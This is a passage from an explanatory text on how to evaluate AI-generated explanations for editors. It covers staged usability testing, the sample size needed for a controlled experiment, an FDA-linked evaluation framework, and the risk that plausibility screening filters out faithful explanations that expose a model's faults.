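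2. **Inspection.** Three to five evaluators carry out a heuristic evaluation of about 24 outputs, including some with very good and very bad metric scores. They see the scores only after they have recorded their own faults. A cognitive walkthrough of the main task follows, and the developers repair what they can.
3. **Think-aloud.** About five editors work through a mixture of right and wrong answers. The team changes the design if they misread it, then tries again with new editors.
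4. **Controlled experiment.** Editors work in silence, with or without the explanation, and the team compares how many right and wrong answers they follow.

The experiment comes last because it needs the most people. If each person judged one wrong answer, the team would need about 170 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 55% in the share of wrong answers that people follow. Recruiting that many people would be wasteful if the design's labels confused the first five editors. The team should also repeat the faithfulness checks after each repair, because new instructions to the assistant can change its answers as well as its wording.

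*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a framework from researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposes a similar order of tests for medical devices. An explanation has to be consistent when the input changes slightly, then plausible, then faithful (the paper's term is "fidelity"). To save medical experts' time, only explanations that pass all three tests go to them for a test of usefulness. Lago and colleagues demonstrated the first three stages on 150 synthetic mammograms, where the explanations were coloured maps instead of text, and didn't carry out the fourth. They leave the pass marks to each application.

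Early screening may discard explanations that people could have used. The survey *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021) cites evidence that explanations written or marked by people score poorly on comprehensiveness and sufficiency across several datasets. A strict filter could therefore reject an explanation that a competent colleague would have given. If the metrics were as unreliable as those Zaman and Srivastava tested, some of the rejected explanations would be faithful.

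Screening for plausibility before faithfulness can also reject explanations that reveal a model's faults. Lago and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates sick from healthy patients by reading patient information in the background of the image. An explanation that highlighted this information would be faithful but look absurd, so it would fail the plausibility test and never reach the experts, even though it would be the best evidence that the classifier was unsafe. Likewise, if the assistant faithfully highlighted "last" in the Eastmere claim, annotators would think the highlight made no sense, but the assistant's developers would learn what to repair. Lago and colleagues also say that plausibility and fidelity need independent assessment, which is hard to reconcile with testing for fidelity only the explanations that people find plausible.

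It is better to use the early metrics to decide how to present an explanation. If the lease highlight fails the faithfulness checks, the screen shouldn't present it as the reason for the answer. The assistant could still show the passage as evidence for the editor to check, as long as it shows the report of the closure beside it. That version can go on to the inspection and the think-aloud study, because its value to the editor doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer. If the purpose were to audit how the model works, the same failure would be a good reason to stop before the inspection.
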